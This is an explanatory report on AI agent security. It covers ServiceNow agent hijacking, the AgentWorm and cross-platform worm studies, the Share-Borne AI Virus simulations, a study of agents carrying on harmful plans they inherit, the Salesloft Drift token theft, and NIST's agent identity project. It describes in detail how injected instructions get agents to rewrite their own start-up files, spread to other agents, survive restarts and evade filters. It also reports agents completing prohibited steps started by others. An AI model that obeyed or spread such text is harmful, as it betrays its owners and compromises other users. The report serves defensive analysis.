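| Stronger account linking | No effect | Prevents the impersonation |
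| Removal of unused agents | Leaves fewer agents to recruit | Leaves fewer agents to misuse |

In supervised mode, an agent has to get a person's approval before it uses a tool. AppOmni says the ticket attack works only when the tools run without supervision. An administrator who had asked for a ticket to be categorised would probably be suspicious of a request to replace its description, but one who approves many edits a day may miss it. A system property can override supervised mode and make every tool run automatically, although ServiceNow leaves it off by default.

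Supervision didn't stop BodySnatcher. The tool that created records was supervised, and the agent asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before making it an administrator. The attacker couldn't see these requests, which went to the preset address, but could wait a few seconds and send a message telling the agent to proceed. The platform accepted that message as the administrator's approval. Supervision would have helped only if the requests had reached the real administrator by another route, such as the push notification that Unit 42 recommends.

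Separate teams limit which agents a hostile ticket can reach. If ten agents share a team, each can recruit nine others, so there are 90 possible handovers. Five teams of two allow only ten. It matters more whether an agent that reads text from ordinary users shares a team with one that can edit records or send email. Separating them loses some of the convenience of discovery, because developers have to plan useful combinations in advance. Separation also doesn't help if one agent can do both jobs, and AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse the agents that remain on the team.

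Giving each connection its own secret would have stopped one leaked secret from opening every customer's system. ServiceNow already let customers create their own secrets, according to ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication*. In a stronger version, the bot never sends the secret, *K*, but uses it to compute a signature for each request:

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{request})$$

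HMAC is a standard function that produces a short code from a secret and a message. ServiceNow computes the same code and compares the two. Someone who intercepts the signature can't use it for a different request. But anyone who steals one bot's secret, *K*, can sign a request containing any email address, and so can still impersonate every employee at that company.

That is why account linking also has to be stronger. AppOmni recommends a second login factor, such as a code from an authenticator app, and says that this would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. ServiceNow's text-message service already offered a stricter linking option, with a verification question and a second factor. Administrators who change the setting also have to make sure that the linking script carries out the check. An outside agent that runs overnight has nobody to enter a code, so it would need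 another form of proof, such as an OAuth token that the employee approved earlier.

ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the shared secret and remove the Record Management agent. Neither step changes the rule that an email address is enough to link an account, and AppOmni warns that customers' own connections may have the same weakness.

Removing unused agents is important because BodySnatcher could start an active agent that nobody had ever deployed. ServiceNow's management software flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days, so a newly installed example agent could remain available to an attacker for three months before being flagged. It would be safer to leave such agents off until someone needs them. ServiceNow has moved some way towards this. Its *Data Discovery util AI agent* describes a supplied agent that outside agents can't use unless an administrator allows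 it.

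## AgentWorm: instructions that spread between agents and survive restarts

The hostile ticket at ServiceNow made one agent recruit another, but the attack ended with that conversation. AgentWorm, a laboratory attack from March 2026, gets an agent to save the attacker's instructions in its own settings, follow them every time it starts, and send them to other agents. Two experiments from 2024 had already spread hostile content through groups of agents, and one included a simple model of when such an infection grows.

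### Two forerunners from 2024

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied text that agents in a multi-agent system copy to one another. They compared self-replicating injected prompts with non-replicating ones, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and varied how much of the conversation each agent could see. In groups of 10 to 50 agents, the number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, accelerating at first and then levelling off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

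Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, spread an attack through an image instead of text. Their simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can process pictures, and each had an album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers altered one image so that agents would pick it whatever the topic and produce a harmful reply. Any agent that saved the image could pass it on the next time it asked a question. Ordinary text instructions infected no agents in this set-up.

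In a run with one million agents, nearly all had produced harmful output before the 32nd round. The researchers started this run by putting the image into 1,024 albums to reduce computation, whereas the abstract describes infecting a single agent. By their formula, starting from one agent would add about 14 rounds under ideal conditions, so the shortcut makes little difference.

### When an infection grows and when it dies out

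Gu and colleagues describe the spread with one equation. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, c\,(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The first term counts new infections, and the 2 appears because only the agents asking questions, half of the total, can infect others in a given round. The second term counts recoveries. An early carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so it infects β/(2γ) others in total. The infection dies out if β is at most 2γ. If β is larger, each early carrier infects more than one other agent on average, and the infection grows until it reaches a share of 1 − 2γ/β of the agents.

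Suppose γ is 0.1, so that an agent stays infected for ten rounds on average, and the infection starts with 100 carriers in a very large population. If β is 0.3, each early carrier infects 1.5 others, and the number of carriers grows to about 165 after ten rounds. The infection eventually settles at a third of all agents. If β is 0.15, each carrier infects only 0.75 others, and the number falls to about 78 after ten rounds. A defence that halves β by blocking half of all transmissions can therefore end an outbreak.

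In this simulation, a full album drops its oldest image, and agents recovered only when this removed the malicious one. When Gu and colleagues cut the albums from ten images to two, the share of agents producing harmful output in round 16 fell from 78% to 54% in one version of the attack, but the share still passed 90% by about round 23. Hostile text in a permanent file would not disappear in this way.

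### How AgentWorm takes over an agent

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, the personal agent in which Cai and colleagues studied subagents. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, edit files and take part in group chats on services such as Telegram and Discord. Its standing instructions are in plain text files. One of these, AGENTS.md, tells the agent what to do at start-up and how to behave in chats. OpenClaw loads this file into the prompt at the start of every session, and the agent can edit it.

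The attack proceeds as follows:

1. An infected agent sends a new agent in a group chat a message claiming that its set-up requires some extra steps in AGENTS.md.
2. The new agent adds the steps in two places, the start-up list and the rules for group chats.
3. At the next start, OpenClaw loads the file, and the agent carries out the attacker's task.
4. When someone else posts in a chat, the new rule makes the agent send them the same steps.

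In the run that Zhang and colleagues reprint, the second agent edited its AGENTS.md file 25 seconds after the message arrived and sent the steps to a third agent 90 seconds later. The attacker only needs to be able to post in a chat that the agent reads, and doesn't need a password or a software flaw. The edit also erases the record of where the text came from. A stranger's message would ordinarily have little authority, but once its content is in AGENTS.md, the model receives it alongside the owner's rules.

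The researchers tested three routes. In the web route, the infected agent shares a link to a page that contains the steps. In the skill route, it recommends an add-on (a "skill" in OpenClaw) that the attacker has published on OpenClaw's marketplace. In the direct route, it types the steps into the chat. Each route carried three tasks in turn: collecting details about the computer, wasting computing power, and fetching further orders from the attacker's web address.

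With five models and 50 trials of each combination, there were 2,250 trials in total. A trial counted as a success only if the steps entered the file, the task ran after a restart, and the agent later included the worm in its reply to a routine message.

| Model | Web | Skill | Direct | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
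| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most attacks sent through messages and links, but followed the same steps nine times in ten when they appeared in a skill's set-up instructions. People install skills to change what an agent does, so a skill that edits the settings may look less suspicious than a chat message that asks for the same edit.

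Each trial allowed up to three attempts, with up to eight conversational turns in each. On DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after the last. If the attempts were independent, three of them would have succeeded 90% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.54)^3 \approx 0.90$$

For GLM-5, the same calculation gives 86%, but the measured rate was 56%. Repeated attempts help the attacker, but an agent that has refused once is evidently more likely to refuse again.

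Zhang and colleagues restarted 90 infected agents five times each, and all 90 files still contained the steps at the end. The agents ran the attacker's task at 78% to 90% of the restarts, depending on the route. Some agents also spread the worm without carrying out its task, so someone who looked only for harmful commands would miss them. Kimi-K2.5 saved the steps in 65% of trials and passed the worm on in 55%, but it ran the task in only 48% because it often rejected the suspicious command.

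### Why rewording both hides and weakens the text

In the direct route, a model has to write out the worm again for each new victim, and models tend to rephrase. Security software that searches messages for a known string would miss a reworded copy, and a detector of copied passages, such as the Virtual Donkey, would have less to match.

But the attack also depends on the wording. Over several hops, the original "coordinator directive" became a "peer suggestion", and the instructions for editing the file became vaguer. An agent has less reason to obey a suggestion, and one that does obey may save an incomplete version. To limit this drift, the worm makes an infected agent ask its victim to paste back the edited file. The infected agent then compares it with the original word by word and sends corrections.

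The web and skill routes avoid most of this problem because the agents pass on only a link or the name of a skill. Every victim then gets the full text from the same place. Zhang and colleagues followed 30 chains per route for up to five hops:

| Route | Average chain length | Success rate of each further hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Direct | 3.0 hops | 74% |

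The skill chains came so close to the five-hop limit that the test can't show how far they would have gone without it. But defenders can block the skill and web routes by removing a central source, which the direct route lacks. If the marketplace deletes the skill or the web host takes down the page, agents can no longer infect others by that route, although the steps stay in the files of agents already infected.

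### From single infections to an epidemic

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle, the projected share of infected agents settles at 95% to 97%, depending on the model. If they clean half, it settles at 37% to 58%. Cleaned agents can become infected again, so frequent cleaning slows the outbreak but doesn't end it.

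The number of contacts matters more than it might seem. With the average success rate of 63% and half the infected agents cleaned per cycle, the infection dies out if each agent has only one contact. By the researchers' formula, with two contacts it would settle at

$$1 - \frac{-\ln(1 - 0.5)}{\ln(1 + 2 \times 0.63)} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%. Nobody has measured how many contacts OpenClaw agents really have, and many owners probably never put theirs in a chat with other agents.

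The projection also treats each contact as an independent chance of infection, using a rate that took up to three attempts to reach in the experiments. The retry results suggest that some agents would keep refusing. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory because real chats contain other messages that distract from the worm and people who might notice it. The high infection shares are therefore better read as a warning about a densely connected population than as a forecast for the 40,000 agents in use.

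### Defences that stop the task but not the worm

Warnings in the agent's own instructions helped somewhat. On four of the models, general advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a statement that outside content is data and never instructions lowered it to 53%. An explicit ban on changing the settings at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%. The warning and the worm can end up in the same file, where the model gives them equal weight and often follows whichever is more specific.

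OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model. One restricts which commands the agent may run. Another, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment and discards their file changes when the session ends.

| Control | Steps saved in the file | Task ran | Worm passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

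Restricting commands stopped all three tasks but hardly affected the spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool. The sandbox stopped the worm from reaching the real settings file, but it doesn't help the model recognise the attack. A sandboxed agent might therefore still pass on a hostile message in the same session it reads it. The propagation test used a fresh channel, so it would not have detected this.

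Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. Thirty-six were backups of set-ups that people had run, and 29 of those required callers to log in. A login check doesn't stop the worm, which arrives in a session that has already passed it. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, but the result is consistent with the inconvenience of stricter settings. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and relaxed the setting. A sandbox that discards changes presumably also discards useful ones, and the researchers didn't measure how much ordinary work an agent can still do in it.

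To check whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw, the researchers adapted the skill route to Hermes Agent, a separate open-source framework with a scanner that checks skills for dangerous patterns. The scanner blocked every original version, but versions rewritten to avoid those patterns passed. The rewritten versions succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes reads a skill's full text only when it is needed in a conversation, which also prevented some infections.

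### Crossing from one platform to another

In May 2026, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* extended the idea to chains that combine different frameworks. The paper withholds the names of the three frameworks it tested while their developers work on fixes. A program that traces how each framework builds its prompts found 31 files or similar stores that an agent could write to and whose contents later returned to the prompt.

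The most useful place to store the worm was in the notes for the "heartbeat", a scheduled check in which an agent looks for work. At the next heartbeat, the agent reads the notes and sends the worm to its shared channels, without waiting for a restart or for someone to post in a chat. An infected agent on one framework passed the worm to an agent on another, and the longest chain reached three hops without anyone adapting the text to each platform.

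The paper also describes a way to find worms that still work after an agent rewords them. One model writes candidate worms, a second summarises or paraphrases them as an agent might, and a third judges whether the instructions still work. The selected texts kept more of their function than ordinary ones, but the paper gives no figures.

The other results are also hard to assess. The paper reports 100% compliance for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without giving the number of trials, and its table of results for each framework contains only ticks. The experiments show that a worm can cross between frameworks, but not how often it would.

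When the researchers turned off an agent's messaging, the worm stayed in the agent's files but didn't spread. When they turned off file writing instead, the worm spread but didn't persist. They had to turn off both to prevent spread and persistence, but an agent that can't save files or send messages is not much use.

The proposed defence therefore blocks an agent from reading a file back into its prompt if untrusted text has entered the file and the agent can still take risky actions. If the agent has to read something from outside, it cannot take those actions afterwards. The paper proves that no worm can persist under these rules, provided the software catches every route into the prompt and treats everything the agent writes after reading outside text as untrusted.

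Like other cautious labels, this one soon covers nearly everything. The paper counts sending a message to another agent as risky, so an agent that followed the rules strictly could not answer a message from an untrusted peer. The paper states that normal work continued but doesn't report how many tasks the agents completed.

### Infection through files that people share

AgentWorm and its cross-platform successor need agents that communicate with one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) simulates an attack that doesn't. Each person in its simulations has a private assistant, and the assistants never communicate. Suppose Alice's assistant reads a report and stores notes in its memory. It later writes a handover document, which Alice gives to Bob for his assistant to read. Hostile instructions in the report can pass through the memory of Alice's assistant into the handover document,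 and from there into the memory of Bob's assistant.

At first, the researchers had each assistant reproduce the attack from memory, but it deteriorated at every hop, as AgentWorm's direct route had. So in the main experiments, the instructions tell the assistant to send every file it writes to a service run by the attacker, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack and returns the file. The assistant only has to retain the attacker's goal and the instruction to use the service. The service also gives the attacker a copy of each file.

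The simulations covered 36 workflows, in areas such as customer support and social event planning, with 3 to 12 assistants each. One file was hostile at the start. The researchers ran every workflow in OpenClaw twice per model.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching a second assistant in the chain | Runs reaching a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
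| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The first column includes the assistant that read the attacker's original file, which is already a third of a group of three. The other columns are better evidence of spread, though they probably understate it for the most vulnerable models because many chains were still spreading when the simulation ended.

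The main limit on spread was how often assistants came across an infected file. Only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read carried the attack, depending on the model. Once an assistant read one, it adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time. In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

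To recover, owners would have to find and clean infected files as well as clear their assistants' memories, because a cleared assistant would be reinfected when it read an infected file again. In one of the larger runs, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections trace back to it. A few files and assistants did most of the spreading. The most active fifth of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% of them infected no others. It would therefore make sense to check the most widely read documents first.

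Blocking uploads to unknown addresses would disable the attacker's service. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that this would make the copies less accurate without removing the mechanism, but the spread reported in the table depends on that service. A filter on what enters memory flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions, but the attackers had not designed their text to evade it.

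Stronger models seem to make the attack more expensive. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find instructions that spread among assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about a fifth of the runs reached a second assistant.

### When agents interrupt the spread

An agent could also stop an outbreak on its own, by refusing a hostile plan or abandoning it halfway. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (September 2026), using 20 simulated workplace tasks, such as handling a refund or releasing software. Each model faced every task in three forms: as legitimate work, as a direct request to do something prohibited, and as a half-finished job in which another agent had already planned the prohibited step. In the third form, the new message was only an instruction to continue.

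| Model | Harm in legitimate work | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each task was run only once and accounts for five percentage points, so Qwen's five-point increase could easily be chance. The other increases are large, and nearly all the outcomes that changed became more harmful. Evidently, a model's refusal of a direct request does not reliably predict what it will do with a colleague's unfinished work.

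The agents were much more likely to stop if the inherited plan was incomplete. When Wu and colleagues cut the history short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases that still contained a complete tool call, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm in any shortened case, but it never completed the safe version of the task. It ran out of time in 22 cases and left 38 unresolved. Inaction may protect others for a while, but it isn't recovery, and the study doesn't measure a recovery rate.

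Such a rate matters because, in the simplest version of the study's model, the growth of an outbreak depends on the product

$$R_0 = d \times q$$

where *d* is the number of agents that an affected agent hands work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that each of them adopts the plan and carries it on. If *d* were 2, a *q* of 0.4 would give 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. A *q* of 0.95 would give 1.9, and it would grow. Stopping affected agents twice as quickly would halve *d* and bring even the second case below 1. These values of *q* are only illustrations. The experiments measured whether an agent carried out a harmful act, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading an outbreak rate from them.

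Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at collaborating. Agents work together by acting on one another's plans, and an agent that distrusts every unusual request will refuse some harmless ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should check each consequential action against its current permissions, no matter who planned it, but they have not tested how much work this would delay. Checking only the few actions that a worm needs, such as changing start-up instructions or sending files to a new address, would probably delay less work, and agents could still share facts and drafts freely.

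### Activity outside the laboratory

All the worms described so far spread only in simulations or on isolated test systems. Evidence from real use is thinner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 506 posts within 72 hours contained prompt injections aimed at their readers, according to a report cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. That count doesn't measure whether any reader obeyed the instructions or passed them on. The same paper cites a report by OpenAI that injections which copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while it was training its models against attacks. OpenAI reported no observed effect outside simulated tools. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation spread attack activity among themselves through messages, without an outsider injecting any instructions.

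## Salesloft Drift: tokens stolen from one chat service, data taken from hundreds of companies

In August 2025, attackers stole customer records from hundreds of companies through Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites so visitors could contact them. Many companies had connected Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, the cloud software where they keep customer records and support tickets. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection, and the attackers stole these tokens. The published accounts describe ordinary token theft with no prompt injection at any step, unlike the laboratory worms, which spread by getting models to follow hostile text.

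### From source code to tokens

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, dates the attackers' first known access to March 2025. Until June, they could use Salesloft's GitHub account, which held its source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers used GitHub personal access tokens, which work much like API keys, to look for more secrets. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and took customers' OAuth tokens.

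CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, and Mandiant's final summary does not explain it either. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an outside analysis, says the attackers moved from GitHub to AWS using AWS access keys stored in the code. This is plausible because Mandiant's list of repairs includes replacing secrets found in code, but Salesloft has not confirmed it.

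Each Drift customer had its own token, unlike the shared secret in BodySnatcher, but Drift stored the tokens together, so one break-in exposed them.

### Three minutes to copy the support tickets

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the breach, dates the Salesforce thefts to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers used the stolen tokens to access Salesforce and count each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They also queried users' names, job titles and phone numbers, and up to 10,000 support cases at a time. The tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

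Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of what the attackers did in its own Salesforce system.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the kinds of record |
| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up how support cases are structured and ran a first broad query |
| 14th | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked the limits on requests |
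| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Started a bulk export of the cases from a new address |
| 17th, 11:15 | Finished the export after 3 minutes 22 seconds and deleted the export job |

Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from logs that remained after the attackers deleted the job. The attackers had copied the subject lines and text of Cloudflare's support cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments.

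Larsen and colleagues conclude that credentials were the main target of the attackers, who searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A simple text search can find long-term AWS keys because their identifiers all start with the same four letters. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send secrets, but they sometimes paste keys or logs into support tickets. The company found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. It had searched for its own secrets, so customers had to look for any other passwords they had pasted. Cloudflare notified customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

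Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A later report by The Hacker News counted 22 that had confirmed an impact. The larger figure may include companies whose tokens the attackers never used, and the smaller one omits any affected companies that had not confirmed it. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* names the security vendors Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium among the victims.

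### Email accounts and the revocations

Salesloft first said, wrongly, that the incident had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google announced that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for mailboxes that a company had connected to Drift. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce data was safe but that one mailbox had been exposed through Drift Email. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

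On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. This cut off the stolen tokens for every customer, but three days too late to protect Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned that it was a victim only on 23 August. Google separately revoked the Drift Email tokens and turned off Drift's connection to Google Workspace.

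Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have given Drift new tokens to store. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so those tokens may not yet have been safe in Drift. Salesforce reduced this risk by disabling the Drift connection, and by 31 August it had disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. It also replaced its centrally managed keys for OAuth connections, which invalidated the affected tokens.

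Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Salesloft couldn't revoke these keys, so each customer had to revoke them at each service. The same applies to a password or cloud key pasted into a support ticket. Cory Michal, AppOmni's head of security, told IT Brew (*Forgot about Salesforce data theft?*, 2026) that such secrets "remain valid until each customer rotates them".

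Drift came back online on 16 September, but not all its connections were restored. According to the news site Salesforce Ben, Salesforce had restored its links to Salesloft's other products on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. IT Brew reports that Drift was still cut off from Salesforce in February 2026. A month later, Salesloft, now called Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually retire Drift and refer customers to a partner's AI sales agents.

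### How far the chain reached

The table separates what investigators and victims have documented from what the attackers only tried or say they did.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From Salesloft's GitHub account to Drift's AWS account | Mandiant's findings, published by Clari/Salesloft | Documented, but not how the attackers crossed over |
| From Drift's AWS account to customers' tokens | Mandiant's findings | Documented |
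| From tokens to Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | Larsen and colleagues, and victims | Documented |
| From records to the secrets inside them | Larsen and colleagues on the search, Cloudflare on 104 exposed tokens | Documented |
| Use of a customer's token at Cloudflare | Cloudflare's logs | Attempted, and failed |
| From secrets to Telus Digital's cloud systems | The attackers' own statements | Claimed |

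The failed attempt took place on 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce system. The attackers used TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches for secrets, to test a Cloudflare customer's API token, but it no longer worked. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests it could have been in data stolen from another Drift customer. If so, the attackers were testing stolen secrets while still collecting records.

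Telus Digital, which runs call centres and other support services for companies, is the most serious candidate for a completed chain. Its Canadian parent company, Telus, disclosed a break-in on 12 March 2026. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that extorts companies, claimed responsibility and said it had found Telus's Google Cloud credentials in the Salesloft data, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Journalists have seen samples that include call-centre records, which support the claim of a theft but don't show how the thieves got in. The group also claims to have taken between 700 terabytes and a petabyte of data, but ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026) reports that Telus had not confirmed that volume. The group's account of the credentials is plausible because the Drift attackers were looking for secrets of this kind, but an extortion group benefits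 from making old stolen data seem dangerous.

The food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026. IT Brew, citing BleepingComputer, reported that the attackers had used data from the Drift thefts and that, according to several sources, ShinyHunters was behind the demands.

It's unclear whether ShinyHunters carried out the original theft. Google tracks the Drift attackers under a separate name, UNC6395, and IT Brew says they are reportedly not part of ShinyHunters, although Michal sees a possible overlap. Either way, ShinyHunters tried to profit from the stolen data. Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that Salesforce told customers on 7 October that it had credible intelligence the group planned to publish data from the Drift incident, and that it would not pay.

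### What would have prevented the losses

Salesloft held the tokens because of Drift's chatbot, but the chatbot played no other part in the theft. A prompt-injection filter would not have helped because there were no injected prompts to detect, nor would a planner like CaMeL, because the attackers never used the model it would have protected. The relevant controls are older ones that restrict where, how and for what purpose a credential can be used.

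Network restrictions would probably have helped most. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of addresses. Google's list of the attackers' addresses has 20 entries, of which 18 belong to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The other two belong to the cloud providers AWS and DigitalOcean. If each customer's Salesforce system had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own addresses, it would have rejected the attackers' connections. The rule would have needed to list exact addresses, because Drift also ran on AWS. A company that allowed all AWS addresses would have admitted the attackers, who first logged in to Cloudflare's system from an AWS address. Even then, the attackers had access to Drift's AWS account and might have found a way to send their queries from there.

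If the tokens had been bound to Drift, so that they worked only with a private key Drift held, a copied token would have been useless by itself. But the attackers could have taken both if Drift had stored the keys next to the tokens. If Drift had kept the keys in hardware that never releases them, the attackers would have had to work through Drift's own systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them.

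Both controls work only when a request comes from the wrong place or the wrong holder. Neither would have blocked the ServiceNow ticket attack, because the platform's own agents acted with an administrator's genuine rights.

Narrower permissions could have reduced the damage even if the attackers had kept a working token. A website chatbot may need to look up a visitor and record a conversation, but it probably doesn't need the text of every old support ticket. If Drift's Salesforce account had been able to create cases but not read them, the attackers could not have exported Cloudflare's tickets or the 104 tokens in them. Narrower permissions would have protected contact details less, because a sales chatbot uses them. Cloudflare recommends giving each outside application only the access it needs and never letting a vendor use an administrator's account.

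Shorter token life would have helped less than one might expect. The attackers also had the refresh tokens, so they could renew their access, and the export took under four minutes anyway. Replacing the refresh tokens regularly might have done more. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. About 4.54 days passed between the attackers' first login and the start of the export. If a weekly replacement had fallen at a random time, the chance of it coming between the two would have been

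$$\frac{4.54}{7} \approx 0.65$$

This figure assumes that the attackers couldn't fetch the new token from Drift, and that they would have taken their time even if they had known about the replacements. But if they had expected to lose access the following week, they could have exported everything on the first day.

Removing secrets from support records would have left the attackers with fewer ways into other systems, and if ShinyHunters' account of the Telus break-in is true, it could have prevented that break-in. It would not have protected the customers' contact details or the rest of the ticket text. Cloudflare's staff found the exposed tokens by searching for known patterns and for strings random enough to be keys. A company could run the same search whenever a customer submits a ticket and blank out any matches before saving it. This search easily catches keys with a fixed format, but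 a password in an ordinary sentence is harder to find, and a strict filter would sometimes delete parts of a log that the support engineer needs. The company would also have to clean its old tickets, since the attackers copied those too.

### Lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

*Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, October 2025) reports a proposed class action in a federal court in Georgia. The suit alleges that the August breach exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with customers of AppFolio, which makes software for the property industry.

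Larger lawsuits against Salesforce are easy to confuse with this one. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) describes breaches at companies including Allianz Life, Farmers Insurance and TransUnion, in which attackers allegedly used social engineering to trick people into giving them access. The panel, which decides whether to combine related federal cases, declined to combine all of these lawsuits because each breach had its own facts.

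In January 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 of the suits against Salesforce (Daily Journal, *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California*, 2026). In May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the combined complaint. A California federal judge largely refused, Rothauser reported in September (*Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach*, 2026). The ruling lets claims about weaknesses in Salesforce's platform proceed but does not decide whether they are true. It concerns data from Allianz, Farmers and TransUnion, so it does not determine who was at fault for the Drift thefts.

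## NIST's agent identity project: what credential standards cover and miss

The Drift attackers relied on copied bearer tokens, a weakness identity engineers were working on long before AI agents appeared. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked how far existing identity standards could also control agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

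### What the project would study

Booth and colleagues want access systems to tell agents from people, give each agent limited rights, link it to the user it works for and log what it does. They also want to track the provenance of prompts and input data, so that a policy could take a text's origin into account before an agent acts on it. This tracking would be directly relevant to the supplier's PDF, but the paper has only one sentence about provenance.

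None of the six standards NIST is considering is designed to record who wrote a passage. OAuth grants access, and OpenID Connect adds information about the user's login. MCP connects models to tools and relies on OAuth for access. SPIFFE identifies programs, SCIM creates and removes accounts across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control bases permissions on the attributes of users and files.

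The paper suggests testing these standards on agents that help with office work, analyse security data, or build and release software. All three would run inside one organisation.

### RAG and outside agents

Booth and colleagues exclude RAG, along with systems that use only a model and its training data, and give no reason. They define an agentic system as one that takes instructions, gathers more context based on them, processes the results and may then act. The purchasing assistant does all of this, even though one of its agents uses RAG, so the exclusion probably applies to systems that search and answer but take no action. If so, the assistant is in scope and Copilot, as EchoLeak attacked it, is not, although hostile text reaches both through the same kind of search.

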